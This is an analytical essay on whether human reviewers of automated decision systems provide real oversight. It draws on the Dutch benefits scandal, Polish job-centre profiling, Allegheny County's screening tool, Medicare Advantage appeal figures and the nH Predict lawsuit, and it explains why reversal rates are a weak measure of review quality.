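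A year later the government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent whom the department had wrongly accused of fraud. The fixed minimum was supposed to spare parents another long argument about their losses. But by mid-2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and only 19,000 had been paid. Amnesty International attributed the delays to poor cooperation between authorities, changing political demands and a procedure so complex it was nearly unworkable. Amnesty also objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for discrimination.

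The scheme eventually paid 44,000 people, which at 30,000 euros each comes to at least 1.32 billion euros. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos, that at least 20,000 of them had not really been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the findings. If the findings are correct, at least 600 million euros went to people who should not have received it.

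The dispute is over whether the department sent parents a letter giving them a chance to respond before it stopped their benefit. The scheme treated parents as victims if the department had not. Officials warned from the beginning that many of these parents had received the letter. The department had records of the letters, but successive state secretaries did not allow the officials assessing claims to use them. Earlier in 2026 the government's own auditors had concluded that the records were accurate.

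The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that finding out how many parents had been wrongly compensated would require reassessing every file. It also explained that when the scheme began, people widely assumed the records were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter.

That decision was understandable after the government had spent years disbelieving parents. A letter in the records also doesn't settle a case. If it was a stop-reminder letter, for example, the parent had been told about the problem but had still lost the benefit too early. But with 30,000 euros at stake in each case, it is hard to justify forbidding staff to look at relevant evidence. The department had presumed that parents were at fault without examining their files properly, and the compensation scheme then relied on the opposite presumption, again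 without a proper examination. The government might have done better to pay a smaller sum at once and check the records before paying the rest.

### What has changed since

The department no longer uses the all-or-nothing approach or the stop-reminder letter, and it has stopped using the intent label to refuse repayment plans. It permanently shut down the risk model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with the GDPR. It also deleted old markers that had sent every new application or change from certain parents to a caseworker, and tightened the rules for adding new markers.

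The parliamentary inquiry that van Nispen chaired concluded that many errors remained in the system and that another scandal could easily happen, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*. The department still wants software to help it choose which files to check, because it cannot examine them all by hand. In late 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit, and said that staff must always assess the applications that such a model selects.

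The tax administration, from which the benefits department has since separated, still has trouble showing that its reviews are real. In 2025 it told the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it used more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases there was no human intervention, or the tax administration did not know whether there was any. Partly because of these answers, the authority asked it that August to submit by 1 December a plan for testing the tools.

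Not every selection needs human intervention, but it is worrying that the tax administration did not always know whether there was any. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), officials summed up the concern that meaningful intervention was sometimes absent or had not yet been demonstrated. They promised to deliver the plan on time. The authority has monitored the tax administration's data protection work under a five-year supervision arrangement since April 2024, so this time an outside body can at least keep questioning the tax administration.

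### Which view the case supports

The scandal is strong evidence against the view that authority to change a decision is enough for real oversight. The staff who reviewed the model's selections made the decisions themselves and could leave a benefit unchanged. They would still have fallen short of a demanding version of the authority test, because they rarely telephoned parents and worked for a department with a savings target. But even if they had investigated every file perfectly, they would still have had to impose a debt of 11,520 euros over a missing 200 euros.

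The influence test has a similar weakness. The reviewers clearly influenced who lost money, since they did not cut every benefit the model selected, but they could not influence how much a family lost for a small mistake. A court that asked only whether a human had really made the decision might have been satisfied, even though the family would have been no better off.

The view that reviewers must control the consequences fits this case better. A pause on collection would have kept some families in their homes, and the power to reduce repayments would have prevented many of the largest debts. Supporters of this view can also point out that compensation came years too late for many parents.

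The case most strongly supports the view that overseers need power over the system itself. If the department had adopted proportionate repayment in 2009, its other failings would have done far less damage. A family might still have lost its benefit because no reminder was sent, but many paperwork errors would have led to debts of hundreds of euros at most. Without that rule change, no power over individual files could have achieved as much.

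Yet several people and institutions did have power over the rule. The department chose it, ministers could have proposed a new law, parliament could have passed one, and the Council of State could have ruled differently at any time. None of them changed it for a decade. Giving someone power over a system therefore does little good unless the people who see the harm can force that person to address it.

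The scandal is poor evidence of what reviewers would do with more time, better information and managers who wanted them to find the department's mistakes. These reviewers worked under a policy of distrust, and some of the intent labels were automatic. Sceptics of human oversight can still find support in the case, since staff did much of the damage themselves and the intent label was nearly always unjustified.

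It is also hard to tell how much each change helped, because five came between October and December 2019. The court reversed its position, the department stopped using the intent label to refuse repayment plans, compulsory collection was suspended, the risk model ran for the last time, and proportionate repayment began.

How much the model contributed to the scandal is particularly uncertain. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it had selected were officially recognised as victims. That is roughly one in eight of the 44,000 people eventually compensated, but the two figures date from different years, and the 44,000 may include 20,000 people who were not victims. How often the model's reviewers were right is also unknown. Dienst Toeslagen chose not to reassess their decisions, partly because the rules and available information might have changed since.

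## Do reviewers use the powers they are given?

Nobody knows how often the Dutch reviewers were right, but researchers elsewhere have looked more closely at what reviewers do when they are allowed to disagree with a system. Some have counted how often reviewers disagree, and others have examined whether they disagree when the system is wrong. Anyone deciding which powers to grant also needs to know whether changing those powers would affect how often reviewers disagree or how well they spot the system's errors.

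How often reviewers overrule a system doesn't show how accurate they are. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and each team cancels 50. The first cancels 45 wrong flags and five correct ones, which is useful work. The second cancels five wrong flags and 45 correct ones. That is 5% of each kind, about what it would get by picking flags at random.

### The profiles that Polish advisers left alone

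In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, according to their "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the procedure. The software took eight answers from existing records, such as age and education, and an adviser interviewed the person to fill in the other 16. The software then scored all 24 answers and assigned a profile. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most employment programmes and had no right of appeal.

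Advisers could replace the assigned profile with another, so they had the power to reverse. According to ministry figures from 2015, they used it in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of advisers had changed a profile at least once, so the low rate can't be due only to staff not knowing about the option.

The process discouraged advisers from overruling the algorithm. They had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why even advisers who were critical of the algorithm rarely overruled it. In a passage from the study quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, one adviser recalled that a trainer, who had helped design the tool, told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will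 check it".

Advisers also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the adviser had to fill in, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. A careful justification could easily have taken as long as the interview.

Advisers could not be sure that all this effort would help. Moving someone from the third profile to the second let them apply for more programmes but did not guarantee a place. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that in 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received this kind of support. Advisers therefore had much less power over whether people got help than over their profiles. An adviser could correct a profile, explain the correction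 to the ministry and still see the person go without help.

### Disagreement that the software did not count

The 0.58% figure covers only open corrections. Advisers could also influence a profile through how they asked questions and entered the answers. For example, the list of reasons for having trouble finding work did not include homelessness, so one adviser ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be that employers did not want people without an address. Staff could also make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score.

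The 2022 study found both these workarounds and a reluctance to overrule the software openly. Advisers therefore had more influence than the correction rate suggests, but nobody could easily check how they used it. Jobseekers did not see which answers their advisers had ticked, and the software recorded an ordinary result. By making open corrections risky, the ministry may have led advisers to exercise some of their judgement where it was hardest to review.

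More corrections would not necessarily have helped jobseekers either. In its handbook, the ministry told advisers they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, and presented jobseekers as people who might lie to get into a better programme. An adviser who followed this advice could use the power to reverse in a way that hurt the jobseeker, whom human review is supposed to protect.

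Nobody established what each person's profile should have been, so it is impossible to calculate how often the advisers were right to leave a profile unchanged. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the tool did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about jobseekers were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. It is hard to believe that a tool with these flaws deserved agreement in more than 99% of cases.

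The government ended the profiling in June 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data protection standards. Job centre staff were among its critics, according to the abstract of *Profiling help for an unemployed person*. They had still corrected few individual profiles, so the low correction rate did not mean they trusted the system.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

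Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Workers at the county's child maltreatment hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score based on information such as criminal records, public medical records and earlier reports about the family.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers could tell when the tool was wrong. For each case, they compared the score the worker saw with the score the tool should have shown, and looked at what the worker decided.

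The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. In a later version of the research, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call such decisions "corrective overrides". The finding is valuable because it concerns experienced staff doing their normal jobs, with real families affected.

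One likely reason is that the workers also heard what the caller said had happened to the child, so they could notice when a low score did not fit. The Polish advisers spoke to the person concerned too, but usually for only a few minutes, and they spent much of that time collecting answers for the software.

The result is still weaker evidence of reliable oversight than it may first appear. Being more likely to reject a wrong score is compatible with missing most of them. If workers rejected 20% of recommendations based on correct scores and 35% of those based on wrong ones, they would show some ability to tell the difference but still follow 65% of the faulty recommendations. (These percentages are invented to illustrate the point.)

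"Wrong" here means only that the tool failed to produce the score it was designed to produce. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, and workers might find that kind of mistake harder to notice. A fault in the inputs may produce a score that obviously conflicts with the family's history, but a poorly designed model can produce plausible scores for years.

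The county had adopted the tool partly to reduce racial bias. In the United States, child protection services investigate over half of all Black children, twice the proportion for white children. A separate study of the tool, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), reports that its recommendations were more racially disparate than the workers' decisions, so the workers' discretion reduced a disparity that full automation would have left in place.

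The smaller racial gap is a benefit if the tool was recommending unnecessary investigations of Black families, but it does not prove that the workers chose the right families. Deciding every case by coin toss would also remove the gap, while leaving many children in danger. A fuller test would establish which investigations were justified, which is difficult when the county never investigates many of the reports.

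### Recruiters and lenders who could ignore the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether human overseers correct discriminatory advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) covers the experiment, which recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the experiment's three stages in detail.

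1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. To measure their effort, the researchers asked them to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To measure their trustworthiness, they gave them a loan that tripled in value and let them decide how much to pay back.
2. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out both characteristics.
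3. That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers told participants with a generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were still as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so the warning made no clear difference. They did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two grades above the second, they chose the first only about 55% of the time.

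The advice still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, while those who used the generic one discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Reviewers can therefore reject a system's advice very often and still let its bias influence the overall result.

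Participants also did not choose well when to reject the advice. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it, and those who had advice earned no more than those who had none. The conference paper describes this as algorithm aversion (too little trust in the system) and participants as overriding fair advice to suit their own preferences. But those preferences influenced choices about equally whether participants had a fair system, a generic system or no system, so the AI neither strengthened nor removed their prejudices.

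These results don't show that a caseworker is unable to recognise a discriminatory output. The payments rewarded participants for picking the best performer, even if a discriminatory system had recommended that person, so anyone who rejected the generic system on grounds of fairness could expect to lose money. The models were also trained on data from the same group of 528 applicants, so their advice was probably more accurate than a real employer or bank could expect. Participants saw only a few characteristics for each applicant and couldn't ask any questions.

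In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. This is a small group of volunteers, but their answers fit the experiment, in which people were completely free to disagree but had no agreed reason to do so.

Polish advisers changed fewer than 1% of profiles, while the professionals in the experiment often went against the AI. One possible reason is that the professionals did not have to justify anything to a ministry. A more basic difference is that nothing happened in the experiment until the participant chose an applicant, whereas in Poland the profile stood unless the adviser took an extra step to change it. People may disagree more readily when they have to make a choice anyway than when they have to undo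 one.

### When people follow advice that suits them

Earlier research had suggested that people trust machines selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in 2023 that Dutch front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, also working in the Netherlands, found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, but civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

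Studies of American judges were often less favourable to human discretion. Besides the research on racial differences that Green cites, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported in 2023 that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so a group that does worse on average can still include a few people whose disagreement is very valuable.

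Reviewers can adopt an AI's bias as well as bring their own, according to more recent work. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names indicated their race. Participants did the task once without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Their choices tended to reflect the bias in the recommendations.

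The bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. The test changed what people were thinking about before they decided but gave them no new power. Simulating the recommendations let the researchers control the amount of bias exactly, but participants had no employer to answer to and no real applicants to meet.

These findings do not support a single rate of automation bias for all reviewers. Whether a reviewer disagrees with the output seems to depend on their prior beliefs and on what other information they have. In the benefits example, a caseworker who has often seen late wages might question the flag at once, while one who already suspects the parents of hiding income might see it as confirmation.

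### What happens when reviewers get more power?

None of the studies described so far changed reviewers' powers and then measured whether they caught more mistakes. In Poland every adviser worked under the same rules on justification and logging. The Allegheny study compared correct and wrong scores, not workers with and without a duty to get approval. The Joint Research Centre varied the AI's advice but left the participants' authority the same.

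Evidence is scarce partly because of what researchers have chosen to study. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) writes in *How Context Matters* that earlier work focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automation, and had not systematically investigated the circumstances in which caseworkers supervise a system. From the Polish case, she identifies four kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. These are a useful guide to what researchers should vary, but a single national case cannot show how much each one matters.

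Access is another obstacle for researchers. Eiermann and colleagues (2026), in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, note that decisions combining human expertise with machine-generated scores have proven difficult to study. An agency might share its old decisions with researchers but refuse to let them change who needs a supervisor's signature.

Experiments that come closer to this question have tended to measure something else. The drone experiment *Don't blame me* measured how knowledgeable participants felt, not how many faults they would have caught. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the make-up of the decision-makers affects whether the people they judge consider the process fair. Perceived fairness matters because people who trust a process may be more willing to take part in it, but a family can consider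 a review fair and still get the wrong result.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving people a way to justify overrides, and monitoring for biases that emerge when people and AI work together. A record of reasons would help an agency find caseworkers who favour people like themselves. In Poland, however, having to give reasons was one of the things that discouraged advisers from correcting profiles. Requiring a justification might prevent bad overrides, good ones or both, and existing studies don't show which effect is larger.

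### A trial that would answer the question

The benefits agency could run a trial that varies two powers and keeps everything else the same. It would assign 80 caseworkers at random to four groups of 20.

| | Caseworker can cancel a flag alone | Caseworker needs a written reason and a supervisor's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Can only confirm or cancel | Group A | Group B |
| Can also hold the case for up to 30 days | Group C | Group D |

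All four groups should have the same training, caseload and working hours. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from having more time rather than from the power. The caseworkers should still be free to spend longer on some files than others. Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops found concentrating on borderline cases more satisfying than checking every answer.

In a seeded error test, each caseworker would receive 100 test files over six months, mixed in with their normal work. The files would be old cases that investigators had already resolved, ten of them wrongly flagged and 90 correctly flagged. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this kind of test mystery shopping and suggests repeating it regularly. No test file should trigger a real payment or letter.

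To measure the effect of the approval rule, the agency would compare groups A and C with groups B and D, with 40 caseworkers and 400 wrong flags on each side. That would give it a good chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from, say, 30% to 45%, if caseworkers within a group do not differ too widely. Comparing groups A and B with groups C and D would measure the effect of the power to pause in the same way.

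The effect of the approval rule could go either way. The following invented results are for 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong.

| Possible result | Hit rate | False reversal rate | Entitled families who still lose money | Ineligible families who keep getting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers cancel alone | 50% | 6% | 50 | 54 |
| Approval mostly stops mistaken cancellations | 45% | 1% | 55 | 9 |
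| Approval discourages cancellations in general | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 |

In the second row, the approval rule is probably worth having. In the third, there are slightly fewer errors in total than when caseworkers cancel alone, but 40 more entitled families lose their money. The agency should also record the cancellations that supervisors refuse. If supervisors are rejecting many good cancellations, the agency should change their instructions, but a more generous supervisor won't help if caseworkers have stopped proposing them.

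The agency should record what happens after a caseworker uses the power to pause. An unsure caseworker might use the extra time to get a payslip and reach the right answer, or might hold the file for 30 days and then confirm the flag without learning anything new. Holds would improve accuracy only if they led to better final decisions, though they would also protect some families from missing a payment in the meantime.

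Old files cannot test a caseworker's main advantage over the software, the ability to contact the family, because nobody can sensibly telephone a family about a case that the agency closed two years ago. Independent investigators should therefore also re-examine a random sample of live cases, perhaps 500 from each group, without knowing which group had handled them. At two hours a case, this would take 4,000 hours. If 10% of flags were wrong, each group would have only about 50 wrong flags, too few for a precise comparison but enough to show whether the results from the test files were badly misleading.

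The agency would have to watch for workarounds like those in Poland. Caseworkers who need approval to cancel a flag might instead edit the wage record so that the software cancels it. Auditors should compare changes to the data across the four groups and count any change that alters the result as a reversal. All groups should see the same notice about logging, because a threatening notice could alter behaviour by itself. In a later trial, the agency could tell half of the caseworkers that it uses the log to improve the software and the other half that they may have to explain each correction.

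Giving real families reviewers with different powers raises an ethical problem. It is easier to justify while nobody knows which arrangement is better and the agency must already choose one without evidence. The agency should correct every mistake the investigators find in live cases, and end the trial early if one group is clearly harming families.

The power to escalate needs a different experiment, one that measures how quickly the organisation finds a shared fault. The agency could plant the same wage error in test files at 40 offices. It would guarantee staff at 20 of them a written answer within 14 days to every report of a suspected fault, while staff at the other 20 would have only the usual email address. The researchers would count the reports and the days until someone identified the common cause. To keep the comparison fair, the people receiving the reports should not know about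 the planted error.

A trial of this kind wouldn't work for the power to suspend a whole system, because too few people hold it. An agency could instead hold an unannounced drill, in which the responsible manager receives evidence of a serious fault and has to decide whether to stop the next payment run. The agency could learn whether this manager knows who has to approve the suspension, and whether the software can be stopped before families lose their money. The results wouldn't show how managers in general behave, since the drill covers only one agency.

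## Do reversal rates show whether oversight is real?

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. Trials and drills take months to prepare, but the reversal rate is easy to calculate because the software usually stores both its own output and the final decision. An agency can calculate it for every office and every month.

A reversal rate near zero is also easy to understand. If caseworkers confirm 9,999 of 10,000 flags, most people will suspect that they have stopped reading the files. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly about lenders in the SCHUFA case. A reversal rate is also easy to supply when regulators want proof that review is real. The Dutch tax administration could not always provide such proof for its selection tools.

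The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency and error detection rate as example indicators and suggests reporting such figures to management. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is more cautious. Its March 2025 draft calls counting rejected outputs a simple method that can serve as a "starting point for further investigation", and also recommends tracking complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. This caution is justified because excellent reviewers and nearly useless ones can produce the same override rate.

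### One equation with three unknowns

Suppose reviewers check N outputs, and a share e of them is wrong. That makes N·e wrong outputs, and reviewers with a hit rate of h change N·e·h of them. The other N·(1 − e) outputs are correct, and reviewers with a false reversal rate of f change N·(1 − e)·f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the reversal rate, r:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The agency's database records the reversal rate, r, but not the error rate, the hit rate or the false reversal rate. Many combinations of those three rates produce the same r. For example, two offices with 10,000 cases each can have the same r even if the other three rates differ widely between them.

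| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers change | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers change | 99 | 89 |
| Total reversals | 189 | 189 |
| Reversal rate | 1.89% | 1.89% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 5% |
| False reversal rate | 1% | 1.1% |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 1,900 |

Examining the reversals would not help much either. About 48% of office A's reversals correct a real mistake, compared with 53% of office B's, so an auditor who read only those files might prefer office B. But of the 9,811 outputs that each office confirmed, only 0.1% are wrong in office A and 19% are wrong in office B.

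All changes also count the same in the rate. A caseworker who restores a family's benefit and one who cuts a benefit that the software had approved each add one reversal. An agency that wants to know whether reviewers protect people has to count restorations and cuts separately.

A high reversal rate is no easier to interpret, because it could come from good reviewers correcting a bad system or from overly suspicious reviewers overturning a good system's correct decisions. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem, and that an organisation should deal with the risks before using it.

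### When a low rate is informative

The reversal rate is much more useful when the software's error rate is also known. Each corrected error requires a reversal, so the share of errors that reviewers correct is at most the reversal rate divided by the error rate. If an audit shows that 20% of office B's outputs are wrong, its reversal rate of 1.89% means that reviewers catch at most 9.5% of the errors. If only one in ten Polish jobseeker profiles was wrong, the official correction rate of 0.58% means that advisers openly corrected fewer than 6% of the wrong ones.

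A reversal rate of zero can be strong evidence that reviewers catch few errors. Suppose the reviewed cases include about 50 known errors, and reviewers changed none of them. If reviewers catch each error with probability h, the chance of missing all 50 is (1 − h)^50. That chance is only 0.5% when h is 10%, and it reaches 5% when h is 5.8%, so h is below about 6% with 95% confidence. With only five known errors, the same calculation rules out only values of h above 45%.

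The calculation assumes that reviewers have a separate chance of catching each error. If all 50 errors come from the software mistaking overdue wages for a permanent rise, caseworkers may miss every one for the same reason and still be good at spotting a wrong address. The 6% limit then applies only to that kind of error.

Someone also has to find out about the 50 errors. For example, a court might rule that a calculation was unlawful, or a later audit might establish the facts. Without that knowledge, zero reversals in 1,000 cases could mean that the software made only one mistake and a reasonably careful reviewer missed it.

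The rate is also useful for comparisons within an agency. If an office assigns files to caseworkers at random, each should receive about the same share of errors. A caseworker who changes 0.2% of outputs while colleagues change 3% must have a different hit rate, a different false reversal rate or both, provided each has handled enough files to rule out chance. A sudden fall across the whole office would also deserve attention if it followed a new daily quota and the software had not changed. An agency can use these differences to decide where to look, though they don't show who is right.

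### What appeals leave out

For appeals, the reversal rate is the share of appeals that change the original decision. This rate has an additional problem because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests for treatment, 100 of them wrongly, and their appeals staff always reach the right answer. One insurer has a long, confusing appeal form, while the other lets people appeal with one click.

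| | Difficult appeal | Easy appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 1 of 900 | 240 of 900 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 95% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 80 | 20 |

Both insurers made the same number of mistakes, but using the success rate to measure wrong refusals would make the first insurer look far worse at deciding requests. The rate would also mislead as a measure of how well appeals protect people, because it would favor the first insurer, which leaves four times as many wrong refusals in place.

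In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people. These insurers often require approval before they cover a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. The figures cover all refusals and do not show how many were influenced by software.

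Insurers overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed. They therefore overturned about 380,000 of 4.1 million refusals, or 9.3%, which doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. If every overturned refusal was a mistake and every upheld one was right, the share of wrong refusals could still be anywhere between 9.3% and nearly 98%, depending on how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong.

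Some overturned refusals were not mistakes in the usual sense. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents the insurer needed. In that case, the reviewer may have handled it properly, although the patient still had to wait.

Appeal and success rates also vary widely between insurers. In 2024, patients appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, while success rates ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. People who rarely appeal may pick their strongest cases, but that can't fully explain the differences in success rates. Some figures from traditional Medicare fit this explanation. In 2022, people there appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, whereas they appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But they appealed a smaller share of refusals for certain outpatient hospital services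 (6.6%) than for ambulance transport, and still won less often (22.2%).

An insurer's refusal rate also depends on what it chooses to review. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance each refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. UnitedHealth's refusal rate was still three times as high, at 12.8% against 4.2%, because it received only 1.0 request per member while Elevance received 3.0. A benefits agency could lower its reversal rate in the same way, by sending caseworkers thousands of simple files that nobody would want to change.

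### Newer figures and the nursing home refusals

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals at 67% for 2025. The fall from 80.7% may not be a real improvement, since the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers and KFF weighted it by membership.

Insurers now have to publish these percentages themselves, but they don't have to say how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0% might have rejected every appeal or received none. Readers also can't use the required figures to calculate what share of all refusals insurers overturned in 2025. The latest figure for the share of refusals appealed is still the 11.5% for 2024.

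The same analysis found that appeals succeeded less often in two other kinds of insurance, 47% of the time in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. Part of the reason may be a stronger safeguard in Medicare Advantage, where a case automatically goes to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds a refusal on appeal. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine the first appeal more closely. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign that outside scrutiny works.

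The inspector general has also examined refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers in June 2024. These insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care professionals. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

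At least 17% of all these refusals therefore ended in the patient's favour. The HHS OIG concluded that some patients were initially denied care they medically needed. It also called the unappealed refusals a cause for concern. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that those refusals were wrong.

Success rates were much lower for two other kinds of care. The hospital association AHA reports from a companion study that insurers overturned 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities, where rates ranged from 14% to 86%. Insurers review the first appeal themselves, so a rate of 14% could mean that the refusals were mostly right or that the appeals staff defended them too readily, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

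### What the nH Predict lawsuit has and has not established

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also appears in a prominent lawsuit, handled half of the nursing facility requests that the inspector general examined and refused 14% of them. Insurers overturned 97% of the NaviHealth refusals that patients appealed. For UnitedHealth's own refusals, the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These findings are about the companies' refusals, not any particular piece of software.

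The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth program that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case, that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family disagreed with the decision to stop coverage and paid for care for nearly a year, until Lokken died.

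The patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgement and that the program had a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which would not show whether the other 99,800 refusals were right.

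UnitedHealth disputes the allegations. Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict supports care planning and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians judge medical necessity, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

The table compares the official figures with the allegation. The third column is the first multiplied by the second, which gives the share of all refusals known or alleged to have been overturned.

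| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser, 2024 | 1.6% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| nH Predict, as alleged in the lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |

The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed part of the case at an early stage. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two claims may proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract.

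In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents, granting the families' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 21 May, the court expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. That date may slip, because the court gave the families more time for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September.

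If the documents show how often physicians departed from the program's prediction, and what happened to patients in those cases, the court would have much better evidence than the 90% figure of whether the physicians really made the decisions.

### How targets and monitoring change behaviour

A regulator worried about rubber-stamping might require every office to reverse at least 5% of outputs. Office A would then have to reverse 500, but only 100 of its outputs are wrong, so at least 400 reversals would replace a correct result with a wrong one. Office B could comply by cancelling another 311 flags at random, which would correct only about 60 of the 1,900 errors it had missed.

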